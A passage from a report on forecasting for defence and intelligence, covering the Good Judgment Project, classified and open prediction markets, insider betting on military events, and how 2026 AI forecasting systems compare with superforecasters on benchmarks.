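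The ICPM used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people over its life, though analysts rarely cited it. Several hundred people took part regularly, a large number for a classified system, but they were spread over many questions, so trading on any one of them could be thin. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on government forecasting, argues in the discussion under Arb's review that this makes markets a poor fit for classified networks, where polls need fewer participants to work well.

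ACE's polls also did better than its markets once the project had its weighting and extremizing algorithms, but the markets beat plain averages and ordinary teams of forecasters. A programme that plans to take a simple average therefore has less reason to prefer a poll.

### What the published percentages compare

Articles about the Good Judgment Project give very different figures for how much more accurate its forecasts were. The figures are mostly compatible because they use different baselines. In each case, "30 per cent better" appears to mean a Brier score 30 per cent lower. Some of the figures come from Tetlock, whom Kokotajlo quotes, and others from Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of Good Judgment, the company that now sells the project's methods.

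| Forecasts | Compared with | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's official forecasts | Control group | 60% in year 1, 78% in year 2 | Kokotajlo |
| The project's official forecasts | Control group | About 70% after two years | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| The project's official forecasts | Four rival teams | 35% to 72% | Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler |
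| The project's best combining method | ICPM | 34.7% | Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler |
| Ordinary teams | Average of the crowd | About 10% | Kokotajlo |
| Prediction markets | Ordinary teams | About 20% | Kokotajlo |
| Teams of superforecasters | Prediction markets | 15% to 30% | Kokotajlo |

The last three rows show how much of the gain came from organising people better. If these gains compound, a team of superforecasters would be 39 to 50 per cent more accurate than a simple crowd average. The project's official forecasts beat IARPA's control group by more than that, perhaps because of the algorithms, or because the control group was weaker than the project's own crowd.

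### Did outsiders beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average intelligence analyst who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. The Washington Times (2014) reported the same margin for the best 1 per cent of forecasters and quoted one of them, a pharmacist who did a little research on Google.

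The best evidence comes from a comparison by Seth Goldstein of IARPA and colleagues, which used 139 questions that ran both in ACE and on the ICPM between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The ICPM had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the Good Judgment Project's best method had 0.15, which is the source of the 34.7 per cent figure. That method, "All Surveys Logit", weighted people's latest poll answers by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then extremized the average.

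That is an impressive result for people without security clearances, but it does not show that superforecasters beat analysts, because the poll included thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. A 2017 paper by members of the project described it as a win for superforecasters, and other writers repeated this, but Good Judgment has since confirmed that the comparison had no group made up only of superforecasters.

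The two groups also used different methods. The volunteers were polled and a sophisticated algorithm combined their answers, while the analysts traded on a market, the ICPM, that probably had too little trading. When Goldstein's team compared like with like, setting the project's own market against the ICPM, the two did about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' answers did notably worse than the ICPM. Arb's reviewers concluded that the algorithm explains part of the gap, and that analysts might have closed much of it if they had been polled and their answers combined in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

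Goldstein's team also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing the results of about twenty methods, which makes it look a little better than it is. This is a minor problem, because several other methods came within 2 per cent of it.

The source of Ignatius's figure is still unclear. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed, so he can't have been quoting the finished comparison. Ruhl says someone leaked early results from ACE. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler suggest he may have seen data from the previous year, but say they do not know.

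On these questions, a market of volunteers who read the news did about as well as a market of people who could also read secret reports. One possible explanation is that the questions were about public events, for which the news was good enough. Another is that people trust information more when it is secret, even when it is no better. Many of the analysts may also have been trading outside their own fields for fun, so the ICPM may be weak evidence about specialists. Arb's reviewers found only one study, still unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. The forecasters did about 3 per cent better.

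### A market against written intelligence reports

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested whether the ICPM could forecast more accurately than real intelligence reports. They turned statements from 41 reports into 99 questions. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014, were considered high-quality, and drew on analysts from several agencies.

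Turning a statement into a question took some interpretation. In one made-up example, a report expresses "moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of widespread violence, and the question might ask whether fighting between two named groups would kill at least 100 people within a week. Of the 99 questions, 71 had precise criteria like this and 28 kept the vaguer language of the reports. The organisers posted all of them on the ICPM.

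The reports contained no percentages, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts, none of whom had written the reports, to supply them. Each reader first gave a personal forecast for a question, then read the report and estimated the probability it implied (the "imputed probability"). The readers then adjusted that estimate for later events and gave an updated personal forecast. The readers were busy, and most questions got only two or three of them.

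The market was more accurate than the reports. Its average distance from the outcome was 0.302, against 0.416 for the reports, a highly significant difference. On average, the market gave a probability of about 70 per cent to what happened, and the reports about 58 per cent. The market was closer on 69 of the 99 questions, and its advantage was similar for precise and vague questions.

The market also had an unfair advantage, because traders could use news that arrived after a report came out. Stastny and Lehner checked in two ways whether this explained the market's lead. If it did, the lead should have grown with the delay between the report and the question, but it shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for those over 50 days. The reports' score also improved only to 0.394 when the readers took later events into account. The second check is more convincing, since questions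 with long delays may have differed in other ways.

Both the market and the reports were poorly calibrated and overestimated how often events would happen. Of the 15 events that the market gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance, 4 happened, as did 4 of the 35 it gave a 20 to 40 per cent chance. Extremizing with a = 2 would have moved a 30 per cent forecast to 16 per cent, closer to the observed frequency, and a 70 per cent forecast to 84 per cent, further from it.

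In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019), a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, argued that the study had not really measured the quality of the reports. Someone who has just written down a personal forecast will find it hard to put it aside when estimating what a report implies. Mandel found a correlation of 0.52 between readers' personal forecasts and their estimates of what the reports implied. Across the five readers, those whose personal forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate forecasts to the reports (a correlation of 0.98). The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the apparent quality of the reports could depend heavily on who read them.

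Mandel's other finding is more damaging to the case for crowds. Readers forecasting alone, before opening the reports, had an average Brier score of 0.194, compared with the market's 0.188, a difference that could be chance. After reading the reports, they improved to 0.150, better than the market, though this difference could also be chance (p = 0.087).

The two sets of figures look inconsistent because Stastny and Lehner put the readers' first forecasts at an average distance of 0.371 from the outcome, well behind the market's 0.302. But average distance penalises forecasts close to 0 or 100 per cent less than the Brier score does, and the market seems to have made bolder forecasts, with more big hits and big misses. On the Brier score, which is the better guide to honest probabilities, the lone analysts were about as good as the market.

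In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) pointed out that readers' personal forecasts and imputed probabilities would be correlated even without bias. If you forecast Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copy the forecasts from a weather website, the two sets will match closely because both will show that summer is warmer than winter. They therefore compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts, which cannot have biased those probabilities. The correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own forecasts. The squares of these correlations differ by about 0.12, so they estimated that bias explains roughly 12 per cent of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

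They also argued that a report should be judged by what its readers understand, since the writers may never have had a number in mind. This is a good defence of the study's practical point, because if experienced colleagues come away from a report with a poor forecast, officials probably will too. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates of what the same report implied differed by 50 percentage points or more.

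But the reply did not address the finding that analysts working alone did about as well as the market. The evidence supports the claim that the ICPM's forecasts were better than those in the reports as people read them, but it does not show that the crowd was the reason. A few good analysts giving numbers might have done as well. Mandel listed other possible reasons for a difference. People on the ICPM chose their own topics, updated when they liked and found out how they had done, while analysts writing reports usually lacked these advantages. He proposed a trial in which analysts using normal methods and people on the market answer the same questions, with some of the analysts using the approved words for probability and others using numbers.

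The reports were still useful apart from their forecasts. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability the report implied, and 32 of those changes improved the forecast. Stastny and Lehner took this as a sign that readers could learn from a report's explanation of events while rejecting its conclusion. Giving forecasters the written analysis as well as the question may therefore help, though 37 cases is a small number.

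### From politics to technology

These results are fairly encouraging for questions about military AI that resemble ACE's. Trained and well-chosen forecasters are good at questions like whether a parliament will approve money for drones this year, or whether a government will sign a declaration on autonomous weapons by June. Forecasters who were accurate on some ACE questions also tended to be accurate on others, and the questions covered many subjects, so the skill probably carries over to military AI to some extent.

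It is less clear how far ahead forecasting skill extends. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five or ten. An army that needs years to buy a defence against drone swarms needs forecasts for the harder period. Comparison classes may help forecast procurement delays, for which there are many past cases, but they are harder to find for a weapon that nobody has used before.

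Technical knowledge may also matter more. Arb's reviewers thought it plausible, with 40 per cent confidence, that expertise would help in a field like machine learning, and suggested recruiting competent practitioners who like forecasting. They also mention that in Foretell, the technology-focused programme, a team that included one of the reviewers finished with a relative Brier score four times better than that of a team of supposed top forecasters. This is a single result, reported by a member of the better-scoring team, but it is a reason not to assume that the best forecasters of elections will be the best forecasters of AI.

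Track records also take longer to build. ACE could pick superforecasters after a year because its questions closed within a year. A programme that asks what armies will field in 2031 could not score anyone's accuracy until then, so in the meantime it would need to rely on records from shorter-term questions or score people by how close they are to the consensus. A 2022 paper that Misha Yagudin quotes under Arb's review found that consensus-based measures predicted accuracy. They would be risky for secret weapons, because the consensus may be wrong and a dissenter may know something the others don't.

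Secrecy also calls for caution with extremizing. The method works when forecasters hold different pieces of information, but most outsiders who forecast Chinese drone swarms will have read the same state media reports and the same few translations. If their average is 30 per cent, moving it to 16 would imply more knowledge than they have. On such questions, a programme should set a to 1 at first and raise it only if scored technology questions, such as those from IARPA's SciCast platform, show that a higher value helps.

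## Deciding who may take part and what stays secret

If outside forecasters have all read the same state media reports, a programme can instead admit only people who can read secret reports, as the ICPM did. ACE and Foretell took volunteers from the public. A programme can also run one platform of each kind.

| | Classified platform | Open platform | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Few. The ICPM had several hundred regular users | Many, including academics, engineers and people from allied countries | Many, but each platform needs enough of its own |
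| Secret facts | Forecasters can use and discuss them | Forecasters have to do without them | Organisers can compare forecasts made with and without them |
| Leaks | Questions and forecasts stay inside government | Questions show what an agency is watching, and an insider may give something away | Sensitive questions can stay on the classified side |
| Manipulation | Hostile outsiders can't easily join | A foreign government can open accounts | Officials can check one forecast against the other |

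Samotin and colleagues asked national security officials whether they would choose a classified forecasting platform, an open one or both. Of the 18 who gave an opinion, three wanted only a classified platform, six wanted both and nine wanted only an open one. One official who wanted only a classified platform feared that an open one would cause intelligence leaks. Another, who wanted both, expected an open platform to attract more people, and a third, who preferred an open platform, worried that a classified market would be "too myopic". The researchers found most of these officials through earlier forecasting projects, so intelligence staff as a whole may be more cautious.

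All the officials interviewed wanted allies to take part. One thought this would probably work only on an unclassified system, and another suggested that a body outside government should run it, as Georgetown University and RAND have done.

Secret facts may be worth less than they sound, at least for ordinary political questions, on which ACE's volunteer market roughly matched the ICPM.

Manipulation is harder to judge. Suppose China wants American officials to worry less about a Chinese deployment, and 100 honest forecasters on an open poll put its chance at 30 per cent on average. If the organisers take a plain average, 150 fake accounts that all answer 5 per cent would lower the forecast to 15 per cent. Giving more weight to people with good records would make this much harder, because each fake account would first have to forecast well for months.

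### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market, the first American attempt at an open platform, never launched. In May 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals for using markets to support decisions, and one of the two winning teams designed the platform. According to Hanson, the George Mason University economist who devised the basic concept, the team first considered running markets inside government agencies. It chose public markets instead because the law made it difficult for agencies to pay each other based on how events turned out, and no single agency was keen to take part.

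The market was to cover Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would predict each country's military activity, political stability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement for each quarter. The team had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit, the research firm that would judge the outcomes, charged too much per country. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a June 2003 paper by Polk, Hanson and colleagues, also listed worldwide measures, including deaths from terrorism and US military deaths.

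Traders could also bet on combinations of events. *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence* (Looney, 2004) reproduces an example from the market's website. A contract on the overthrow of the Jordanian monarchy cost $0.35, one on the Iraqi regime lasting more than a month into a war cost $0.50, and one that paid only if both happened cost $0.30. Dividing 0.30 by 0.50 gives a 60 per cent chance that the monarchy would fall if the Iraqi regime held out. If the regime collapsed sooner, the chance was (0.35 − 0.30)/0.50, or 10 per cent. An official could read this as a warning about the side effects of a long war, but the prices would not show that one event caused the other, a caution the economists Wolfers and Zitzewitz give about such markets in general.

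There were so many combinations to bet on that the market needed more traders than the team could expect. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls "a serious failure". The team then turned to an automated market maker, which was more accurate than the alternatives in laboratory tests. Its losses were to be covered by a $50,000 subsidy, so individual bets could not exceed a few tens of dollars. Only a bank would know who the traders were.

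On 28 July 2003, days before registration was due to open, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan accused the Pentagon of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. Wyden called the idea "ridiculous and grotesque". The next morning the defense secretary announced the programme was over. Hanson says nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusation was true or whether they could drop the offending parts, and that DARPA did not reply.

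Hanson maintains that the accusation was false, because the team had not planned any contracts on individual attacks. The trouble came from a sample screen in the faint background of the website, which showed the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colourful examples. In *A Good Idea, Killed by Bad P.R*, Postrel quotes the economist Hal Varian, who wrote in 2003 that assassination futures "were not among the planned securities, contrary to most press reports".

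The critics exaggerated, but they had some basis for concern. Traders could nominate contracts on particular events, and the operators would decide which to allow. One planned contract tracked deaths from terrorism. That May, DARPA itself had described the wider programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. Hanson later found that better-informed press articles were more favourable to the market (Econlib, 2005), though he was hardly a neutral judge.

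Looney thought the limits on bets would have stopped terrorists from making much money. He expected the market to work best on general subjects such as economic growth, where many people know something, and less well on urgent threats, where few people do and emotion might drive the price. He proposed an internal version for government analysts, with perhaps a few selected academics, businesspeople and contractors. The ICPM, which opened six years later, was close to what he proposed.

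### Why government platforms use points

The ICPM used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. An analyst who had bet $500 on a coup would have a reason to write a report that made the coup look likely, or to withhold a fact until she had finished buying. With points, she would have little to gain except a place on the leaderboard.

Hanson argued for financial rewards in Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004). He said that people in a bureaucracy "know there are certain things their bosses want to hear", and that money gives them a reason to be honest. The pressure to please bosses is a real problem, but money isn't the only answer. A Brier score also rewards people for stating what they believe, and organisers can hide forecasters' names from their managers. Points do have a drawback when someone wants to distort a market, since losing them doesn't hurt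 an outsider with no reputation to protect.

### Betting on real wars

Private companies have since built much larger markets. Monthly trading rose from below $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to the Center for American Progress' *Unregulated Prediction Markets Create a National Security Risk and Invite Government Corruption*. Wars and other geopolitical events probably account for a small share. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Ultimate Price of Prediction Markets* reports more than $1 billion in trading on such events since 2022.

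Several well-timed bets have led to suspicions of insider trading. In June 2025 more than a dozen accounts won over $600,000 by betting on a surprise attack on Iran hours before it happened, according to Small Wars Journal's *After insider bets on Venezuela and other military action* (2026). In early 2026 a trader called "Magamyman" made more than $553,000 on Polymarket, one of the largest platforms, from a bet on when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. An American and Israeli strike killed Khamenei shortly after the bet. In May 2026 CBS News reported that nine connected accounts had won 98 per cent of their bets on military actions and made more than $2.4 million.

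Only one of these disputes has a named defendant, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Special Forces master sergeant. He allegedly helped plan the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and used what he knew to bet on it. Prosecutors say he turned $33,934 into more than $400,000, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier goes on trial over alleged $400,000 Maduro raid bets* (2026). That is like buying contracts that pay $1 for about 8 cents each, so other traders must have thought Maduro's removal unlikely. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026.

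The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, collects most of these cases in *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk* (2026). The group argues that the markets tempt people who know secrets to reveal them through their bets, and may even tempt them to change an operation to win a bet. It wants Congress to ban contracts on all military matters and to bar officials in all three branches of government from prediction markets.

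The evidence for the first danger is fairly strong, though uneven. Reporters find these accounts by looking for big winners after the event, and with enough traders some will win big by luck. A 98 per cent success rate is less impressive if a trader mostly buys near-certainties, although those rarely produce profits of $2.4 million. POGO also cites the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which found that large bets on unlikely outcomes succeeded unusually often in military and defence markets. This is better evidence because it covers a whole class of bets, but it doesn't show whether the winners were insiders or good analysts. POGO gives no example of anyone changing an operation to win a bet.

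POGO also asks why the government should tolerate large markets when senators rejected a small one in 2003. But the size of the bets matters, and Van Dyke's alleged stake would have been hundreds of times the limit in DARPA's market. POGO also repeats a complaint about "spying and surveillance" as if it were about the market, but Hanson says the Senate had voted to cut the funding because of a different project in the same office.

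Betting can also lead to threats against journalists. Motta and Ralston note that gamblers have sent death threats to a journalist who was covering an Iranian missile attack on Israel. Programmes that rely on press reports to settle forecasting questions therefore have another reason to avoid cash prizes.

Regulators and platforms have responded piecemeal. In April 2026 Polymarket withdrew a market on whether rescuers would find an American pilot shot down over Iran, after Representative Seth Moulton criticised it. Moulton also asked the company to remove 219 other war-related bets. On 4 December 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts in the United States, approved a rule on them. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the commission expects to find that contracts settling directly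 on war, terrorism or assassination are contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority" of cases.

POGO wanted a ban, but under the rule the commission will review each contract for up to 90 days, and a contract can stay on sale if the commission issues no order by then. Americans can also reach Polymarket's main platform by hiding their location, because it operates offshore and does not check customers' identities.

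### What prices could tell officials

Supporters of these markets reply that prices reveal knowledge people would otherwise keep to themselves. Looney points out that terrorists could already profit by betting against airline shares, and that a market in the attack itself would make such trading easier for officials to see. The market maker would lose money to well-informed traders, but the Pentagon would be buying their information.

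Evidence from ordinary financial markets is mixed. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, traders quickly singled out the shares of Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part, months before an official panel identified the fault. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, shares in the maker of the booster rockets, by then called Alliant, fell about 12 per cent. But suspicion later settled on insulation from a fuel tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen only about 3 per cent.

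Even an accurate market price is useful only to people who don't already know the answer. American commanders knew about the raid on Maduro, so they could have learned nothing about the plan from a jump in the price, but the Venezuelans could have taken it as a warning. Supporters have a better case when the secrets belong to another country. A Chinese officer who bet on a drone exercise would be giving information to Washington. But a public market can't attract only foreign leaks, and the United States has many secrets of its own to protect.

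### Secrecy and military AI

A published question can leak information. The earlier question about whether the Pentagon's annual report would describe Chinese drone swarms as operational reveals very little, because everyone knows the Pentagon watches them. Asking whether a particular radio link will resist jamming by next June would show China which weakness interests American planners, and the forecast would show how confident they could be in the link. Thirty questions about one technology, each harmless alone, may together reveal as much as a single careless one. Organisers can let an outside body choose the open questions and keep the most specific ones on the classified platform. They could also add decoy questions, but these would waste forecasters' time.

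Restricting a platform to people with security clearance excludes many engineers at AI companies and defence contractors, who often know whether a system works before officials do. They could join an open platform, but their employers' confidentiality rules may prevent them from using what they know.

A poll would also dilute their knowledge. If 200 outsiders put the chance of a successful trial at 20 per cent and three engineers who have seen the test results say 95, the simple average is 21 per cent. In a market with an automated market maker, a single engineer could move the price from 20 to 95 per cent. With b set at 100, this would cost 277 points and earn a profit of 156 if the trial succeeded. The market makes better use of the engineer's knowledge, but on an open platform the jump would suggest to everyone that someone with inside information had traded. A foreign agent willing to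 lose 277 points could produce the same jump.

A small private panel would suit these people better. Engineers would sign confidentiality agreements, declare their employers and give probabilities that the organisers report separately from the crowd's. They may overrate their own company's products, so the organisers should score them like anyone else. The organisers should also exclude people who can decide the outcome, such as a manager who sets the date of a trial. The panel should not pay for correct answers, because a manager who could earn money by predicting a date might be tempted to change it.

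Officials could run the same question on classified and open platforms to help them judge the value of secret evidence. If cleared forecasters say 70 per cent and the public says 25, officials know that the estimate depends heavily on secret evidence, and they should keep the difference secret too. After enough such questions have closed, they can compare the two groups' Brier scores to see whether the secret evidence made the forecasts better.

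## Using AI systems as forecasters

Asking the same question on two platforms requires two groups of forecasters, and forecasters' time is scarce. From 2017 to 2020, IARPA paid research teams to find out how much of the work could be done by software.

### People and machines together

According to IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, machines could process far more data than analysts but lacked their judgement, so a system that used both might forecast better than people alone. By early 2020 the finalists were the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and Raytheon BBN, part of an American defence contractor. USC Viterbi's *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (2020) mentions two of the questions, which asked whether a G7 country would acknowledge a military attack on Syria before December 2018 and how much oil Venezuela would produce in October 2019. Software could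 extrapolate from past oil production, but the Syria question had no similar data series.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes the Californian team's trial, which ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. The 547 forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. The team's system, SAGE, randomly divided them into three groups. One group saw past data, another also saw a machine forecast, and the third could adjust the machine's settings. A separate control group of 538 people saw neither charts nor machine forecasts. The machine forecasts that people saw came from a standard statistical method for extending a series of numbers, which could handle only 177 of the questions.

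SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, counting each machine forecast as eight people of average skill if the question had a data series and as four otherwise. Its best Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, was 0.3065, 10 per cent better than the control group's 0.3398.

Most of the improvement probably did not come from the machines. SAGE's best forecast also used the control group's answers, so it drew on twice as many people, and it averaged their answers in a better way. When the researchers recalculated the result without adding the machine forecasts at the end, they still got 97 per cent of the improvement. The machines may have contributed to that 97 per cent too, because many of the forecasters had looked at machine forecasts before answering. Combined forecasts from people who had seen them were 6 per cent better than those from people who hadn't, but the difference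 was not statistically significant. Individually, only the more skilled forecasters did better with machine forecasts.

Machine forecasts were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers removed human forecasters at random, accuracy fell less if the combined forecast included machine estimates. On 153 questions with suitable data, the best statistical model also beat the plain average of the human forecasts, but not the best weighted combination of them.

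Benjamin and colleagues concluded that machines forecast well when there is plenty of historical data, but badly when events are rare or unusual. On that view, a programme tracking military AI could have used software to forecast defence budgets and people to forecast whether an army would field a drone swarm. Language models have since changed this division of work, because they can use news and reports as well as numerical data.

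### How a 2026 AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a language model connected to a search engine, plus ordinary software that runs the model several times and combines the answers. Such a system could be given the earlier question of whether, by the end of 2028, Chinese state media will name a particular army unit that trains with a vehicle-launched swarm.

The model first plans its research. It might search for every broadcast that shows the Atlas system, then for the units that received earlier drones. The best systems choose each search based on what the last one found. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested such systems at the company FutureSearch. A typical one read between 5 and 20 pages in full and took five or six minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model in their test, forecast more accurately when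 it did its own searching (a Brier score of 0.131) than when it had to rely on summaries prepared in advance (0.153).

Next the model looks for a base rate from comparable past cases, as trained human forecasters do. If state media had named units for two of ten earlier drone systems within two years of showing them, it might start from 20 per cent and adjust for anything unusual about Atlas. Metaculus's instructions for its own test bots require the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario leading to each answer. They also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

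The software repeats the whole process because a single run is unreliable. Liptay and colleagues ran the same system eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 38 per cent of the questions, some runs gave a probability above 50 per cent and others gave one below.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and reports that a plain average of the runs was hard to beat. When a language model read all the forecasts and chose a final number, the result was worse than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The system did better with a supervisor model that looked for points on which the runs disagreed, such as a fact or base rate, and made further searches to settle them.

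The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50 per cent, so an event with a true chance of 85 per cent might get a forecast of 60 per cent. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the extremizing formula that shifts every forecast up or down. Past results determine both a and the constant. If a is 2 and the constant is 0, a forecast of 60 per cent becomes 69 per cent.

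Liptay and colleagues measured the effect of these additions on 1,367 questions about events in late 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored 0.130. Averaging four forecasts, two from Claude and one each from Google's and OpenAI's models, gave 0.125. Their full system, which also used forecasts for related questions and corrected for known biases, scored 0.119.

### How accurate they are now

By late 2026 the best AI systems were forecasting short-term public events about as well as the best human forecasters. Three ongoing comparisons support this, though each has a different weakness.

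ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues 500 questions in each round. Half come from data series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and half from forecasting platforms, which have included the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also outranked superforecasters for the first time on the questions from forecasting platforms. These questions are usually harder for software because many concern one-off events.

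The human side of the comparison is weak because the 39 superforecasters made their forecasts only once, in July 2024, and so answered different questions from the newest AI systems. The institute adjusts for difficulty, which on platform questions means subtracting the Brier score of the market price. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 such questions and the market 0.1003, giving them an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score is −0.0220, so it beat the market by slightly more, but on other questions.

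Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A further problem is that ForecastBench includes the market price in the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than copying that price would have done. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 on its index without the price and 68.1 with it. Answering 50 per cent every time would score 50, and copying the price would score about 71.

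Most questions about military AI have no market price, so a government can't assume that a system will be as accurate on them as it is on ForecastBench. But the basic models also lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so their poor score without a price is weak evidence of what those systems can do.

The Metaculus Cup is a more open contest, in which people and machines answer the same questions over a season of about four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the number of questions at about fifty a season, including who would win Nepal's elections. In spring 2026 people came first and second, and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest by 20 August. In October the news agency AFP reported that AI systems had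 finished first and second. With about fifty questions, luck has a large influence on the rankings, and de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

FutureEval, also from Metaculus, is the fairest test of the three. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers so the bots can't copy them. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots on 99 questions. Metaculus chose those bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't affect the selection.

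On yes-or-no questions the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the professionals gave it. The bots averaged −1.25, which is equivalent to giving the outcome about 69 per cent when the professionals gave it 70. In the second quarter of 2025 their average was −20.03, equivalent to about 57 per cent against 70. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap shrank again in summer to −0.26, well within the range of chance.

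The professionals were still better individually. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Good Judgment also argues, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, that its superforecasters are not the same as Metaculus professionals. Even so, *Not So Fast* cited the professionals' "large margin" over language models as evidence for human skill, which the 2026 results no longer support.

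| Test | Human side | Measure of skill | How far ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 39 superforecasters, July 2024 | Brier score adjusted for difficulty | About two months for the leading AI entry, which dates from May 2026 | Parity, July 2026 |
| Metaculus Cup | Anyone who enters | Total points over about 50 questions | Within a season of about four months | AI first and second, summer 2026 |
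| FutureEval | Ten professionals | Ratio of the probabilities given to the outcome | Less than five months | −1.25 in spring, −0.26 in summer 2026 |

### What the tests leave open

None of these results covers the time horizons that matter most for buying weapons. A system entered in May can be scored by July only on questions that have closed by then, and nobody can yet know how well a 2026 system forecasts events in 2031.

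The tests also consist mainly of questions about what will happen, whereas officials often want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them. Like the Policy Analysis Market's prices, conditional forecasts also do not show whether the action would cause the outcome. If an AI system forecasts that China is more likely to field swarms if the United States sends autonomous drones to Japan, rising tension might explain both events.

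One possible remedy is to forecast each combination of background conditions separately. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but manageable for software. No study shows that this works. The institute is testing causal forecasts on *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

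Rare events pose a separate problem because errors in forecasting them barely change average scores. If an attack has a 2 per cent chance and the system forecasts 0.5 per cent, its expected Brier score worsens by only (0.02 − 0.005)², or about 0.0002. Liptay and colleagues' benchmark, with 1,417 questions, can detect differences of about 0.004. Yet an official might prepare for a 2 per cent risk and ignore a 0.5 per cent one. Platt scaling, the usual correction, could make the problem worse. With a = 2, it would turn a 2 per cent forecast into 0.04 per cent.

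The systems also have weaknesses in judging people. Expert forecasters examined 130 of the Claude system's worst forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Many of these errors concerned whether leaders would do what they had announced. In October 2025, for example, when a Nigerian university union was threatening an indefinite strike, the system gave a 72 per cent chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week, relying heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". FutureSearch's better system gave 30 per cent because negotiations were making progress, and no such strike took place. Defence ministries and arms makers also announce more than they deliver, so a programme should test its AI forecasters on old procurement promises before relying on them for new ones.

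Such a test is hard to run properly because the answers can leak. A model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search engine may return an article written afterwards. FutureSearch reduced the second risk by giving its systems a frozen collection of about 15 million documents. But Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions' October 2025 start date. Live tests such as FutureEval largely avoid leaks, but their organisers must wait for each outcome.

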